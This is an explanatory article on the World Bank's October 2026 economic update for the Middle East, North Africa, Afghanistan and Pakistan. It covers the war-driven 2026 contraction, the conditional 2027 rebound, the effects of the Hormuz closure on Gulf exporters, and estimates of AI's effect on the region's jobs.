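# The World Bank's October 2026 report on AI, jobs and growth in the Middle East

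## The report, the region it covers and the war behind its forecasts

The World Bank, a Washington-based lender that finances and studies development in poorer countries, published *From Divide to Opportunity: AI, Jobs, and Growth* on 6 October 2026. The report is the Bank's twice-yearly economic update for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, which the Bank calls MENAAP. Half of it is a growth forecast for 2026 and 2027, and the other half is a study of artificial intelligence (AI) and how it might affect the region's jobs.

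The Bank expects the region's output to fall by 2.1% in 2026. If the war that began in February subsides, it expects output excluding Iran's to grow by 7.8% in 2027. It estimates that AI could automate less than 10% of the region's jobs and could make workers more productive in 13% to 20% of them. The job figures come from EconoTimes' *World Bank forecasts regional contraction as conflict cuts oil output* (2026), an account of the event that the Bank held on the report and released on 5 November.

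The war causes the contraction, and AI doesn't cause the rebound either. The Jerusalem Post's *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war* gives the Bank's three reasons for the rebound: oil and gas production recovers, trade routes return to normal, and growth looks high because the year before was unusually bad (a base effect).

### Who writes it, and why it has two halves

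The report comes from the office of Roberta Gatti, the Bank's chief economist for the region. The office also signed the April 2026 edition, according to its French summary, the World Bank's *Les enjeux du conflit et des politiques industrielles pour le développement* (2026). The October 2025 edition, Gatti, Ozden and colleagues' *Jobs and Women* (2025), has fourteen authors, with Gatti listed first. The Bank publishes such updates for six regions twice a year, ahead of its spring and annual meetings with the International Monetary Fund, according to the World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026).

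Each edition pairs the short-term outlook with a different theme. The April 2024 edition covered debt, according to the World Bank's *Middle East and North Africa Economic Update*, the web page of the chief economist's office. In April 2026, the theme was industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries.

The Bank published a global study, *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2026. Its October updates for Africa, East Asia and the Pacific, South Asia, and Europe and Central Asia also covered AI, so it would probably have chosen the same theme for this region without a war.

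Employment connects the report's two halves. Speakers at the November event discussed the costs of the war and then AI and jobs. The Bank's regional vice president said that gaps in skills, infrastructure and business activity limit what these economies can gain from AI. The "divide" in the title refers to differences in AI readiness, meaning the electricity, connectivity, data, skills and institutions a country needs to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a blog post published a week after the release, ranks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the top 25 countries for AI development and computing capacity, and describes the contrast within the region as one of the sharpest in the world. For the less prepared countries, the Bank recommends "small AI", its term for cheap, task-specific tools that run on basic devices with weak connections and unreliable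 power.

The report's growth forecast covers two particular years and can be checked against actual growth, but its job estimates have no date. They describe what AI could technically do to existing work, and would be just as valid if employers took twenty years to act on them or never did.

### The region and its groups

MENAAP has 21 members, from Morocco to Pakistan. The World Bank's *Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan & Pakistan Economic Update* (2026), the page for the April edition, lists Djibouti and the West Bank and Gaza as members, but not Israel or Turkey. In April 2024 the series still covered only the Middle East and North Africa, so older regional averages are not directly comparable with the new ones. Including Pakistan, which has roughly 250 million people, makes a large difference to any count of the region's workers.

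A regional average obscures large differences, because the region includes both Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, and Yemen, one of the poorest. Sorting the countries into four groups makes the figures easier to follow.

| Group | Economies | How the war reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Direct damage and lost exports; Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have no sea route except through the Strait of Hormuz |
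| Other oil exporters | Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya | Iran and Iraq are in the war zone; Algeria and Libya ship across the Mediterranean |
| Developing oil importers | Djibouti, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Tunisia | Dearer fuel and food, higher borrowing costs, and possibly less money from relatives working in the Gulf |
| Economies in conflict | Afghanistan, Lebanon, Syria, West Bank and Gaza, Yemen | New displacement and rising prices on top of older crises |

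The last group overlaps with the others because it is based on violence rather than oil. Lebanon and Afghanistan also import their fuel, and Iraq, an oil exporter, has also come under direct attack.

### The war up to October 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026. A.Moneim (2026) calls it the US-Israeli war on Iran in *Regional conflict slows MENAAP growth outlook to 1.8% in 2026*. By 27 March, when the Bank closed its data for the April edition, the fighting had directly affected Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and the Gulf states, and its economic effects on Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan were growing.

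The most important event of those first weeks for the forecast was the near halt of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel between Iran and Oman that is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by water. Attackers struck several tankers near the strait, and between 2 and 22 March an average of five ships a day went through, down 95% from 96 a day in the same weeks of 2025.

In normal times, about 20% of the oil the world consumes passes through the strait, as does about 20% of the trade in liquefied natural gas (gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it). Closing the strait makes oil and gas scarcer and more expensive for everyone, and it prevents most Gulf producers from selling at the higher price. Once their storage tanks are full, they have to stop pumping. Gulf oil production fell from about 26 million barrels a day before the war to about 16 million in March.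 Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026) names aviation as the other mainstay of Gulf business that the war has hit.

A ceasefire came in April, and a memorandum of understanding followed later. Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026) mark both on a chart of oil prices that runs to July in *Global Monthly*, a World Bank bulletin. The ceasefire did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. A photograph in Fitzgerald's *World Bank says Middle East economy to contract 2.1% in 2026* (2026) shows a giant billboard in Tehran's Revolution Square on 28 April that reads "The Strait of Hormuz remains closed".

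By late July hostilities between the United States and Iran were escalating again. Indermit Gill, then the World Bank's chief economist, told Reuters that in a bad case they could drag world growth down to 1.3% in 2026, from 2.9% the year before, according to AsiaOne's *Escalating Middle East war could slash global growth to 1.3 per cent* (2026). The damage outside the region has so far been much smaller, which the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* attributes to quick adjustment in energy markets, government support and heavy investment in AI. That investment is the only part AI plays in this account of the war's economic effects, and it concerns the world economy, not the region's recovery.

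The war was still going on when the Bank released its report on 6 October. A photograph from 2 October shows ships anchored off the Omani coast near the Strait of Hormuz. It accompanies *Easing of Hormuz Shock to Drive Saudi Growth to 7.9% in 2027* (2026), an interview with Gatti in Asharq Al-Awsat. On the day of the release, the same newspaper carried a statement by the Saudi civil aviation authority that attacks on the airports of Jazan and Najran had injured three people. At the November event, Gatti said that Gulf oil output had made only a limited recovery. The Bank's 2027 forecast was therefore conditional on the conflict subsiding, which the Bank could only hope would happen in the coming months.

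### Economic and AI terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for price changes. This adjustment matters a lot for oil exporters, because a higher oil price raises their revenue but does not by itself raise their real GDP. If a country sells half as many barrels as last year at twice the price, it earns the same amount, but its real oil output has halved, which lowers its real GDP.

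In January 2026 the Bank expected the region, excluding Iran, to grow by 4.2% that year. In April it lowered the forecast to 1.8%, a cut of 2.4 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages). Calling this "a cut of 2.4%" would badly understate it, because the expected growth rate fell by 57%.

Generative AI produces text, code, images or speech on request. For example, the Bank's April edition includes a labeled sketch of an iceberg that illustrates a point about industrial policy. The staff had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, draw it in January 2026.

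Exposure is how much of a job AI could technically do or help with, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. A bookkeeper who spends the day on invoices and letters has high exposure, even in an office with no AI software and frequent power cuts. A bricklayer has almost none. Richer countries have more desk work, so they have more exposure. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported a study that found 30% to 32% of employment in high-income countries is exposed to generative AI, compared with at most about 15% in low-income countries.

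Exposure to AI can lead to automation or augmentation. Automation is when AI does tasks in place of a worker. For example, if software reads invoices and enters them in the ledger, the firm needs fewer bookkeepers. Augmentation is when AI makes workers more productive while they stay in their jobs, as when a teacher uses a model to draft exercises at three levels of difficulty and spends the time saved on pupils who are behind. The two can overlap. If three bookkeepers with good software can do the work of five, each of the three has become more productive, but the other two may lose their jobs.

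### The shortage of jobs before the war

The region lacked jobs long before February 2026, even in years when its economy was growing. In October 2025 the Bank expected growth to pick up to 2.8% that year and 3.3% in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Signs of improvement in the economic outlook for the Middle East* (2025). It still devoted the thematic half of its October 2025 edition to employment. Peace would bring back the oil revenue but, on that record, would not solve the jobs problem.

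The region's working-age population will grow by 220 million over the next 25 years, an increase of 40% and the second largest of any region, according to the World Bank's *Driving Job Creation in Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan, and Pakistan* (2026). These figures imply growth from about 550 million people today to 770 million, or nearly nine million more each year. Many of them will look for paid work, which young people already have trouble finding. The World Economic Forum (2024) described youth unemployment in the Middle East and North Africa as the highest in the world.

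Women are the largest group without work. Only one in five is in the labour force, the lowest share of any region, as Fast Company Middle East reported from the Bank's October 2025 edition. The labour force includes people looking for a job as well as those who have one, so the share of women who work is lower still. The other four in five are not counted as unemployed, so the region can have a moderate unemployment rate and still have a vast amount of unused labour. The Bank estimated in 2025 that removing the barriers to women's work could raise GDP per person by 20% to 30% in Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan.

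Many of those who do work have informal jobs, without a contract, social insurance or official registration. They include street traders, day labourers on building sites and unpaid helpers on family farms. Such work is mostly manual, and generative AI can take over very little of it. The Bank attributes its low estimate of how much employment AI could automate to the prevalence of manual work. The estimate partly reflects how few people in the region have office jobs, so it doesn't show that the labour market is healthy.

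The office jobs that do exist matter more than their number suggests. In lower-income countries, Dawn reported, the jobs most open to automation tend to be relatively good ones, and clerical and administrative work has long been a way into decent employment, especially for women and young people. These workers are often already online, even in poor countries, so employers could replace them fairly quickly.

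## The forecast of a 2.1% contraction and a 7.8% rebound

The World Bank forecast the region's 2026 growth four times during the year, and each figure was lower than the one before. January's forecast includes Iran, April's and June's leave it out, and October's appears to include it again, so part of the difference between the figures comes from the change in coverage.

### Four forecasts for one year

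In January the World Bank (2026) expected the region to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.9% in 2027, after an estimated 3.1% in 2025. Oil accounted for most of the improvement. OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries that agree on production levels, had been pumping more, and the Bank expected the extra output to outweigh falling prices. It assumed that the ceasefire in Gaza would hold and that tensions with neighbouring countries would not escalate. The first risk it listed was renewed armed conflict. Faster productivity gains from AI, especially in the Gulf, were among the few developments it thought could raise growth above the forecast.

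On 8 April, less than six weeks into the war, the World Bank (2026) forecast 2026 growth of 1.8% for the region, now excluding Iran. It attributed most of the loss to Iraq and the GCC, whose growth forecast it lowered from 4.4% to 1.3%. President Trump had announced a two-week ceasefire the evening before, and Iran's foreign minister had promised safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Dawn's *World Bank cuts Middle East growth forecast after energy sector turmoil*. The Bank still considered a worse outcome than its forecast more likely than a better one.

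On 11 June, the World Bank forecast growth of 1.6% in its *Global Economic Prospects Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan, and Pakistan* (2026). Its figures for all six GCC countries were the same as those that MEED, a Middle East business magazine, had reported from the April edition, so the further cut of 0.2 points must have come from other countries or from small differences in how the two publications calculate the average. The World Bank (2026) assumed that disruption from the war would taper off by the end of 2026 and forecast growth of 5.0% for 2027.

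For a few weeks that looked reasonable. The memorandum of understanding came on 17 June, and by the end of the month oil cost about as much as it had before the war. Then the fighting escalated again. By September the price was close to its wartime high, and closures of the strait were still holding back oil shipments, according to the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far*.

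The October forecast of a 2.1% contraction reflects that second escalation. The Bank now expected GCC output to fall by 4.3%. It also expected the economies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to shrink, though in June it had still forecast growth for both. It expected the developing oil importers to grow by 4.3%, up from its January forecast of 3.9%, so the region's exporters account for the entire downgrade.

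| Forecast | 2026 growth as published | Includes Iran? | 2026 growth without Iran | 2027 growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.6% | Yes | About 4.2% | 3.9%, with Iran |
| April | 1.8% | No | 1.8% | |
| June | 1.6% | No | 1.6% | 5.0%, without Iran |
| October | -2.1% | Apparently | About -1.4% (estimate) | 7.8%, without Iran |

### Which countries the figures cover

The 3.6%, the widest of the Bank's January averages, covers 18 of the 21 members. The notes to the January tables list the region's ten oil exporters, including Iran, and eight importers: Afghanistan, Djibouti, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Tunisia, and the West Bank and Gaza. The Bank left out Lebanon, Syria and Yemen because their prospects were too uncertain. Their economies are small and would hardly change the average, but some of the people the war has hurt most live in these countries.

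Iran's economy is large enough to affect the regional forecast. In April the Bank stopped publishing forecasts for Iran beyond the fiscal year that ended on 20 March 2026, citing exceptionally high uncertainty. MEED noted that this had no recent precedent in the Bank's twice-yearly updates. Iran was already dealing with tighter sanctions and social unrest when the war began, and its future exports depend on how the war ends. In October the Bank again published a 2026 forecast for Iran, a 7.7% contraction, but still left the country out of the regional figure for 2027.

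Two signs suggest that the 2.1% contraction includes Iran. First, at the November event, Gatti compared it with January's figure of 3.6%, which includes Iran. Second, the contraction follows growth of 3.3% in 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Projects Regional Growth to Reach 7.8% in 2027* (2026), whereas in April and June the Bank put 2025 growth without Iran at 4.0%.

Iran's weight in the average can explain that gap. In January the Bank expected growth of 3.6% with Iran, about 4.2% without it, and -1.5% in Iran itself. If *w* is Iran's share of regional output, then

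3.6 = (1 - *w*) × 4.2 + *w* × (-1.5)

which gives a share of about 10.5%. For 2025, the Bank's estimate for Iran was a contraction of 2.8%. Combining that with 4.0% for everyone else, at the same weights, gives 3.3%, the figure in the October report.

The same method gives an estimate of the 2026 contraction without Iran. Iran produces about a tenth of the region's output, so if its economy shrinks by 7.7% and the whole region shrinks by 2.1%, the other countries together shrink by about 1.4%. This is approximate because the published figures are rounded and the Bank measures Iran's growth over a fiscal year that starts in March.

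Including or excluding Iran makes little difference to the comparison between January and October. The forecast fell by 5.7 percentage points with Iran and by about 5.6 without it. Coverage matters much more for the forecasts in between. In June ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab news agency, reported the new 1.6% alongside January's 3.6%, which suggests a cut of two points, but the Bank's own like-for-like figure was 2.7 points. Comparing June's 1.6% with October's -2.1% overstates the later cut, giving a fall of 3.7 points when the fall without Iran was about three.

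### How much of the lost output the rebound recovers

Suppose the region's output in 2025 was 100. A 2.1% contraction would take it to 97.9 in 2026, and 7.8% growth would then take it to about 105.5 in 2027. Under the Bank's January forecast, made before the war, output would have been 103.6 in 2026 and 107.6 in 2027. Output would therefore be 5.5% below that forecast in 2026 and, even after the rebound, about 2% below it in 2027.

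Growth averages 2.7% a year over the two years, compared with about 3.7% on the January path. The combined shortfall is nearly 8% of a year's output. Returning to the January path in 2027 would require growth of almost 10% that year and would still not recover that loss.

Because of the base effect, the same level of output in 2027 gives a different growth rate depending on output the year before. Without a war in 2026, output that year would have been 103.6, and reaching 105.5 in 2027 would have meant growth of 1.9%, a poor year for the region. Reaching the same 105.5 from 97.9 means growth of 7.8%.

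This arithmetic treats the two forecasts as if they covered the same countries. If Iran is left out of both years, output falls by an estimated 1.4% to 98.6, then rises to 106.3. The January path without Iran would have reached nearly 109, so the gap is still about 2%. Including Iran in both years requires a guess about its growth in 2027. If its output stayed flat, regional growth would be about 7% instead of 7.8%, and regional output would be nearly 3% below the January path. If Iran's output shrank by another 7.7%, regional growth would be a little over 6%.

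The Bank raised its forecast for 2027 growth, excluding Iran, from 5.0% in June to 7.8% in October because it now expected a much worse 2026. Its forecast for the level of output in 2027 fell slightly. With 2025 output set at 100, the June forecasts imply output of 106.7 in 2027, and the October forecasts imply 106.3.

The forecast of a 7.8% rebound is optimistic about how quickly the region can recover. It implies that the region will regain within a year nearly all the output that the Bank cut from its 2026 forecast between June and October. There is a good argument that oil can recover this quickly, because producers can restart many of the wells they shut once ships return. Damaged gas plants and power stations take longer to repair. In April, Gatti warned that wrecked infrastructure, lost skills and cautious investors can hold an economy back even if the fighting stops immediately. The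 war has continued for months since then, so there is more such damage to repair.

### The condition for the rebound, and events since October

The forecast 7.8% rebound depends on the conflict subsiding by the end of 2026 and on shipping recovering. A truce alone would not be enough, because the Strait of Hormuz could stay closed, as it did after the April ceasefire.

The date matters because annual growth compares a year's average output with the previous year's. Suppose a six-month delay keeps output at its 2026 average until the middle of 2027, when it jumps to the level the Bank expects for that year. Growth in 2027 would be about 3.9%, half the forecast. The region would eventually recover just as much, but part of the rebound would count as growth in 2028.

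The Bank set the same deadline in June, when more than half of the year remained. By October less than three months remained, and the fighting had spread. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen aligned with Iran, stepped up their missile strikes on Saudi Arabia. On 21 October the US State Department ordered some diplomats and their families to leave US missions there, according to Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026). These attacks threaten the forecast because Saudi Arabia has kept up much of its oil trade by sending crude through a pipeline to the Red Sea, whose southern entrance lies off Yemen.

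By early November, Gulf oil output had recovered only a little, and neither part of the condition had been met.

The Bank sees a longer war as the main risk to its forecast. In April it warned that this would also reduce trade and tourism and strain government budgets. In October it added a second risk, El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall around the world and could worsen food shortages while humanitarian aid is shrinking. Pakistan and Afghanistan are directly exposed because El Niño affects their monsoon, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reopening the strait would not protect their harvests from it.

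### What other forecasters expect

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its own regional outlook on 22 October. It expects output to fall by 1.3% in 2026 and grow by 6.6% in 2027, a milder fall and a weaker rebound than the Bank's. The IMF's main forecast also assumes a later end to the war, with the conflict abating in early 2027 and trade gradually returning to normal during that year. In April the IMF had assumed that energy production and transport would recover within months, and it had forecast growth of 1.1% for the Middle East and North Africa in 2026 and 4.8% in 2027, as GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reported.

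Differences in method explain part of the gap between the IMF's and the Bank's forecasts. The IMF's October figure covers the Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan, without Afghanistan, and its regional group has traditionally included Sudan, Somalia and Mauritania, which the Bank counts as part of Africa. The IMF also customarily weights countries by purchasing power, which accounts for a dollar buying more in Cairo than in Doha, while the Bank's main average uses market exchange rates. Purchasing-power weights give Egypt and Pakistan, which are growing, a larger share of the average and the shrinking Gulf economies a smaller one. This weighting would be expected to produce a milder contraction even if the two institutions had the same forecast for every country.

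Private forecasts vary more. Speakers at the November event described a wide spread among roughly 30 to 40 of them, according to EconoTimes. BMI, a research company owned by Fitch Solutions, has one of the gloomier forecasts. In August it expected the Middle East and North Africa to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and grow by 8.5% in 2027. Two months earlier it had forecast a fall of only 0.9% for 2026. According to Arab News' *MENA economy set for 8.5% rebound in 2027 after deep 2026 slump* (2026), BMI calculates that this would be the region's deepest downturn in four decades, worse than the 2.5% fall during the pandemic in 2020.

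| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | Implied 2027 output (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, October | -2.1% | 7.8% | 105.5 |
| IMF, October | -1.3% | 6.6% | 105.2 |
| BMI, August | -3.3% | 8.5% | 104.9 |

The three forecasts differ by two percentage points on growth in 2026 and by almost as much on growth in 2027, but the levels of output they imply for 2027 are within 1% of each other, because those with a deeper fall also have a stronger recovery. They cover different sets of countries, so the levels match less closely than this suggests, but the forecasts seem to differ mostly in how much output the region loses during the war. All three forecasters expect it to recover most of that output soon afterwards. If they are wrong about this, their forecasts for 2027 could agree and still all be wrong in the same direction.

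The IMF also names a risk involving AI. Investors have bid up markets partly because they expect AI to raise productivity. If they changed their minds while interest rates were rising, borrowing could become more expensive for countries in the region that depend on foreign lenders. Disappointment over AI elsewhere could therefore hurt these economies before they have gained much from using it.

### Why the world forecast fell by only 0.1 points

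The Bank cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points, to 2.5%. The forecast was already at that figure in June, according to Profit's *World Bank cuts Pakistan region growth forecast to 1.6%* (2026). In the Bank's bad case, growth would be 1.3% if energy disruptions worsened and spread to financial markets. They had not spread to financial markets by the autumn, and share prices recovered strongly after the April ceasefire, helped by optimism about AI.

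The region's size partly explains why the Bank cut its world forecast so little. The region produces roughly 4% of the world's output, so cutting its growth by 5.7 points lowers world growth by only about 0.2 points. That is still more than the Bank's entire cut to the world forecast, so, allowing for rounding, its forecast for the rest of the world must have held steady or risen slightly. This is surprising after one of the largest oil supply disruptions in decades.

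Buyers got oil by other routes and from other sources, and they used less of it. Pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried an extra 2.8 million barrels a day around the strait. Brazil, Kazakhstan, Venezuela and the United States kept exporting, and oil companies and governments drew on their stocks. Demand fell by an estimated 5.8 million barrels a day, more than half of the ten million that Gulf producers had stopped pumping.

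Natural gas was harder to replace. Prices rose in Europe and East Asia, which buy gas by ship. They hardly changed in the United States, the world's largest economy, which has exported more gas than it imports since 2017.

Growth figures also don't reflect some of the economic harm to other countries. Oil briefly rose to nearly $120 a barrel, about two-thirds more than just before the war. Between January and September, private forecasters lowered their average estimate of world growth in 2026 by only 0.1 percentage points, but they raised their inflation estimate by about 0.8 percentage points, to 3.4%. Long-term interest rates in rich countries rose after the second escalation and pushed up borrowing costs in poorer countries, including those that buy no Gulf oil.

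## Oil and gas exporters: why Qatar, Kuwait and Iraq lose most

Qatar produces roughly a tenth of the GCC's output, but it accounts for nearly half of the 4.3% contraction the World Bank expects for the group in 2026. The Bank forecasts that Qatar's economy will shrink by 20.9%, Kuwait's by 14.6% and Iraq's by 12.4%, according to The Jerusalem Post. It expects falls of only 2.0% in Saudi Arabia and 1.6% in the United Arab Emirates. All five countries face the same high world energy prices, but they differ mostly in whether they can get oil or gas to a buyer without using the Strait of Hormuz.

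### How a closed strait stops production

Gulf producers closed wells once their storage tanks were full, and by March their oil output had fallen by 38%, from about 26 million barrels a day to about 16 million. Output fell much less than shipping through the strait because pipelines took some of the oil to ports outside it, and domestic refineries and power stations kept using some of the rest.

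Attacks closed other sites. An IMF spring outlook attributes the lost oil output in Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE to both strikes and precautionary shutdowns by operators. It also estimates a loss of about 500 million cubic metres of natural gas a day.

Gas production stops sooner than oil production because liquefied gas is hard to store. Qatar chills its gas to about -162°C at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefaction site, and pumps it into specially built ships. Its tanks hold only a few days of production, according to the World Bank's April country note, *Qatar* (2026). By the end of March, Qatar had halted all liquefaction.

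From March to July, Qatar's gas production averaged about 67% less than a year earlier. Exports of liquefied gas fell by 96%, according to Jewish Insider's *Qatar's LNG exports plunge 96%, costing Doha $24 billion* (2026), which equates the loss to about five months of government revenue. Production probably fell less than exports because Qatar kept producing gas to burn in its own power and desalination plants and to pipe to the UAE.

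### Why high prices helped in 2022 but not in 2026

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, higher oil prices raised growth in the region's oil exporters, according to the World Bank's *Uncertainty amidst conflict and indebtedness weighs on the outlook* (2024). The Gulf's sea lanes stayed open, and for most of that year OPEC+ let its members pump more, so exporters sold more barrels at higher prices. The extra barrels raised real GDP directly, and governments could spend the extra money at home.

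Oil prices are high in 2026 because Gulf producers cannot ship. In June the Bank expected Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $94 a barrel in 2026, 36% more than in 2025, according to MEED's *Conflict to push global growth to post-pandemic low* (2026). At that price, an exporter earns less than before only if its sales volume falls by more than about 26%.

Higher prices have more than made up for Saudi Arabia's lower oil output. Its oil revenue has risen, even though its government expects oil activity to fall by 21.8% this year, according to *البنك الدولي* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The economy still shrinks because real GDP excludes price changes. Price rises have come nowhere near doing the same for Qatar, whose gas would have to sell for 25 times its earlier price to make up for a 96% fall in exports.

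Exporters outside the war zone may gain from the higher prices, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). In this region, these could include Algeria and Libya.

### The forecasts by country

The Bank's forecasts for the Gulf have worsened sharply since the spring. In April it expected output to shrink by 5.7% in Qatar and 6.4% in Kuwait (Cabral, 2026, *World Bank expects Middle East economic growth to slow*), but to grow by 3.1% in Saudi Arabia and 2.4% in the UAE (The Daily Tribune, *World Bank Warns of Long-Term 'Scarring' From Iran War Across Middle East*). By October it had cut its forecasts by 15 percentage points for Qatar, eight for Kuwait, five for Saudi Arabia and four for the UAE. Fitzgerald describes the result for Qatar as its worst performance in five decades.

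| Economy | Routes for oil and gas exports | World Bank, 2026 | IMF, 2026 | IMF, 2027 | 2027 output implied by the IMF (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Strait, apart from a gas pipeline to the UAE | -20.9% | -15.6% | 18.8% | 100.3 |
| Kuwait | Strait only | -14.6% | -16.7% | 17.1% | 97.5 |
| Iraq | Mostly the strait, plus a northern pipeline to Turkey | -12.4% | -16.0% | 19.0% | 100.0 |
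| Bahrain | Strait only | | -11.3% | 13.9% | 101.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Strait, plus a pipeline to the Red Sea | -2.0% | -3.3% | 7.9% | 104.3 |
| UAE | Strait, plus a pipeline to Fujairah | -1.6% | -3.9% | | |

The IMF is less pessimistic than the Bank about Qatar and more pessimistic about Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It still forecasts a smaller contraction for the whole region, which supports the idea that the regional totals differ largely because the two institutions weight countries differently.

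Oman is the only GCC country whose main ports all lie outside the strait. Weighted by the approximate size of their economies, the forecasts for Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE already account for all of the GCC's average contraction of 4.3%. If Bahrain's economy also shrinks sharply, as the IMF expects, Oman's has probably held steady or grown. This is hard to reconcile with the Jerusalem Post's description of the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the least affected GCC members, which would mean that Oman's economy shrinks by more than 2%.

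### Pipelines and ports outside the strait

Saudi Arabia built its East-West pipeline in the 1980s, when Iran and Iraq were attacking tankers in the Gulf. It runs from the eastern oilfields to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and published estimates of its capacity before the war ranged from five to seven million barrels a day. The UAE has a smaller line that runs from its inland fields to the port of Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman and can carry about 1.5 to 1.8 million barrels a day.

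Both pipelines were carrying oil before the war, so only their spare capacity could replace lost shipments. Without the extra 2.8 million barrels a day they carried, Gulf producers might have had to shut down nearly 13 million barrels a day of production instead of 10 million.

Iraq's pipeline to the Turkish port of Ceyhan starts in the north, but most of the country's oil comes from the south, around Basra, and leaves through the Gulf. The Bank estimates that Iraq and Iran are each producing at 55% to 70% of capacity. Kuwait has no export pipeline and could build one only across a neighbour's territory.

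Qatar's problem is harder to solve with a pipeline. Its customers in Europe and East Asia receive gas by ship, so gas piped to a coast outside the strait would need a second liquefaction plant there, which would cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Qatar's existing pipeline to the UAE serves buyers in the Gulf and cannot replace sales to Europe and East Asia.

The Saudi route is also vulnerable, because a pipeline to the Red Sea does not help if the field that feeds it stops producing. On 22 October MEED reported that Brent had reached $112 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi oilfield. The Bank had published its forecast of a 2.0% contraction two weeks earlier, and it was already milder than the Saudi government's forecast of a 3.6% fall. If the non-oil economy grows by 3.2%, as the government expects, the Bank's figure implies that oil activity falls by about 16%, compared with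 21.8% in the government's forecast.

### How much growth a full recovery takes

Qatar's output would fall from 100 to 79.1, so it would have to grow 26% to return to 100. Kuwait would need to grow 17% and Iraq 14%. Saudi Arabia would need only 2%, and the Bank forecasts growth of 7.9% there in 2027.

Narayanan (2026) reported in *Gulf economies set for 10.3% rebound in 2027 if oil flows rebound* that the Bank forecasts growth of 10.3% for the GCC as a whole in 2027. The forecast assumes that oil production and shipping return to normal from early 2027. Saudi Arabia makes up about half of the group's output, so the other five countries would have to grow by about 13% on average.

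Kuwait and Iraq could plausibly grow that fast if most of their lost output comes from wells that operators closed for lack of ships. Qatar also has to repair Ras Laffan. The Bank's April note puts the damage at 17% of export capacity. Oxford Economics' *Iran war set to push GCC economies into recession* puts it at 17% to 20% and estimates that repairs will take three to five years and cost Qatar $20 billion a year in revenue.

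The Bank's forecast for Qatar is close to what a rough calculation gives if the damage keeps oil and gas output from recovering in 2026. Before the war, oil and gas made up a little over a third of Qatar's real GDP, say 36%. Suppose they ran normally in January and February and at a third of the usual level for the rest of the year, as gas did from March to July. Their output for the year would be 44% of the 2025 level, and if the rest of the economy didn't grow or shrink, GDP would fall by 20%.

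If ships returned on 1 January 2027 and every undamaged part of the industry restarted the same day, oil and gas output would reach 83% of its 2025 level. GDP would grow by 17% to 18%, one of the fastest rates in the world, but would still be 6% lower than in 2025. The rest of the economy would have to grow by nearly 10% in 2027 to close that gap.

The real restart will be slower, because the Bank expects it to take weeks or months even in better conditions. The IMF assumes that the strait starts to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions are close to normal by October. If production rises steadily between those months, the same calculation gives Qatar growth of about 7% in 2027, while the IMF forecasts 18.8%. That forecast looks high, although the IMF also expects a smaller fall in 2026 and so may be assuming that more gas is already flowing.

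Qatar was expanding its gas industry when the war began, mainly through the North Field East project, and has postponed the expansion to 2027. If it meets that schedule, the new plants could lift its output above the 2025 level before repairs at Ras Laffan are finished. The Bank warns that the conflict could hold up investment, so further delays are possible.

### Aviation, tourism, food prices and public budgets

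The war has also hurt businesses outside oil. Airspace closures disrupted flights and tourism in Qatar. In Saudi Arabia, Houthi attacks on airports, including Riyadh's King Khalid International, killed and injured people and interrupted air traffic, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Albert and colleagues reported that business survey readings in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still below pre-war levels in June, even though oil prices had fallen back and a memorandum of understanding was in place. Oxford Economics expects the damage to tourism and domestic demand to last much longer than the fighting, because visitors will return only once they think the Gulf is safe.

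In April, the Bank expected growth in Qatar's services sector to slow from 4.4% in 2025 to 0.3% in 2026. Services make up a little under half of the economy, so the slowdown would take nearly two percentage points off GDP growth. The loss of gas would take off much more.

Food has become more expensive because the Gulf states import most of their food, much of it normally through the strait. In June food prices in Qatar were more than 12% higher than a year earlier, while prices overall had risen by only about 2%. Food inflation was above 7% in Bahrain and Oman. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, and in Qatar most of them are migrants. Migrants are also more likely to lose their jobs, since 93% of working non-Qataris are in the private sector, while 82% of working Qataris work for the state or its companies.

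Public budgets, like GDP, depend on export routes. Oil and gas provide about 80% of the Qatari government's revenue. In April the Bank expected Qatar's deficit to widen from 1.0% of GDP to 3.7%, but that forecast assumed GDP would shrink by 5.7%. With a contraction more than three times as deep, the deficit will probably be much larger. Qatar can draw on a large sovereign wealth fund, and its public debt was only about 41% of GDP in 2025. Kuwait also has a large fund. Iraq has no comparable savings and relies on oil for about 90% of state revenue, so a long closure threatens the government salaries and pensions of millions of Iraqis.

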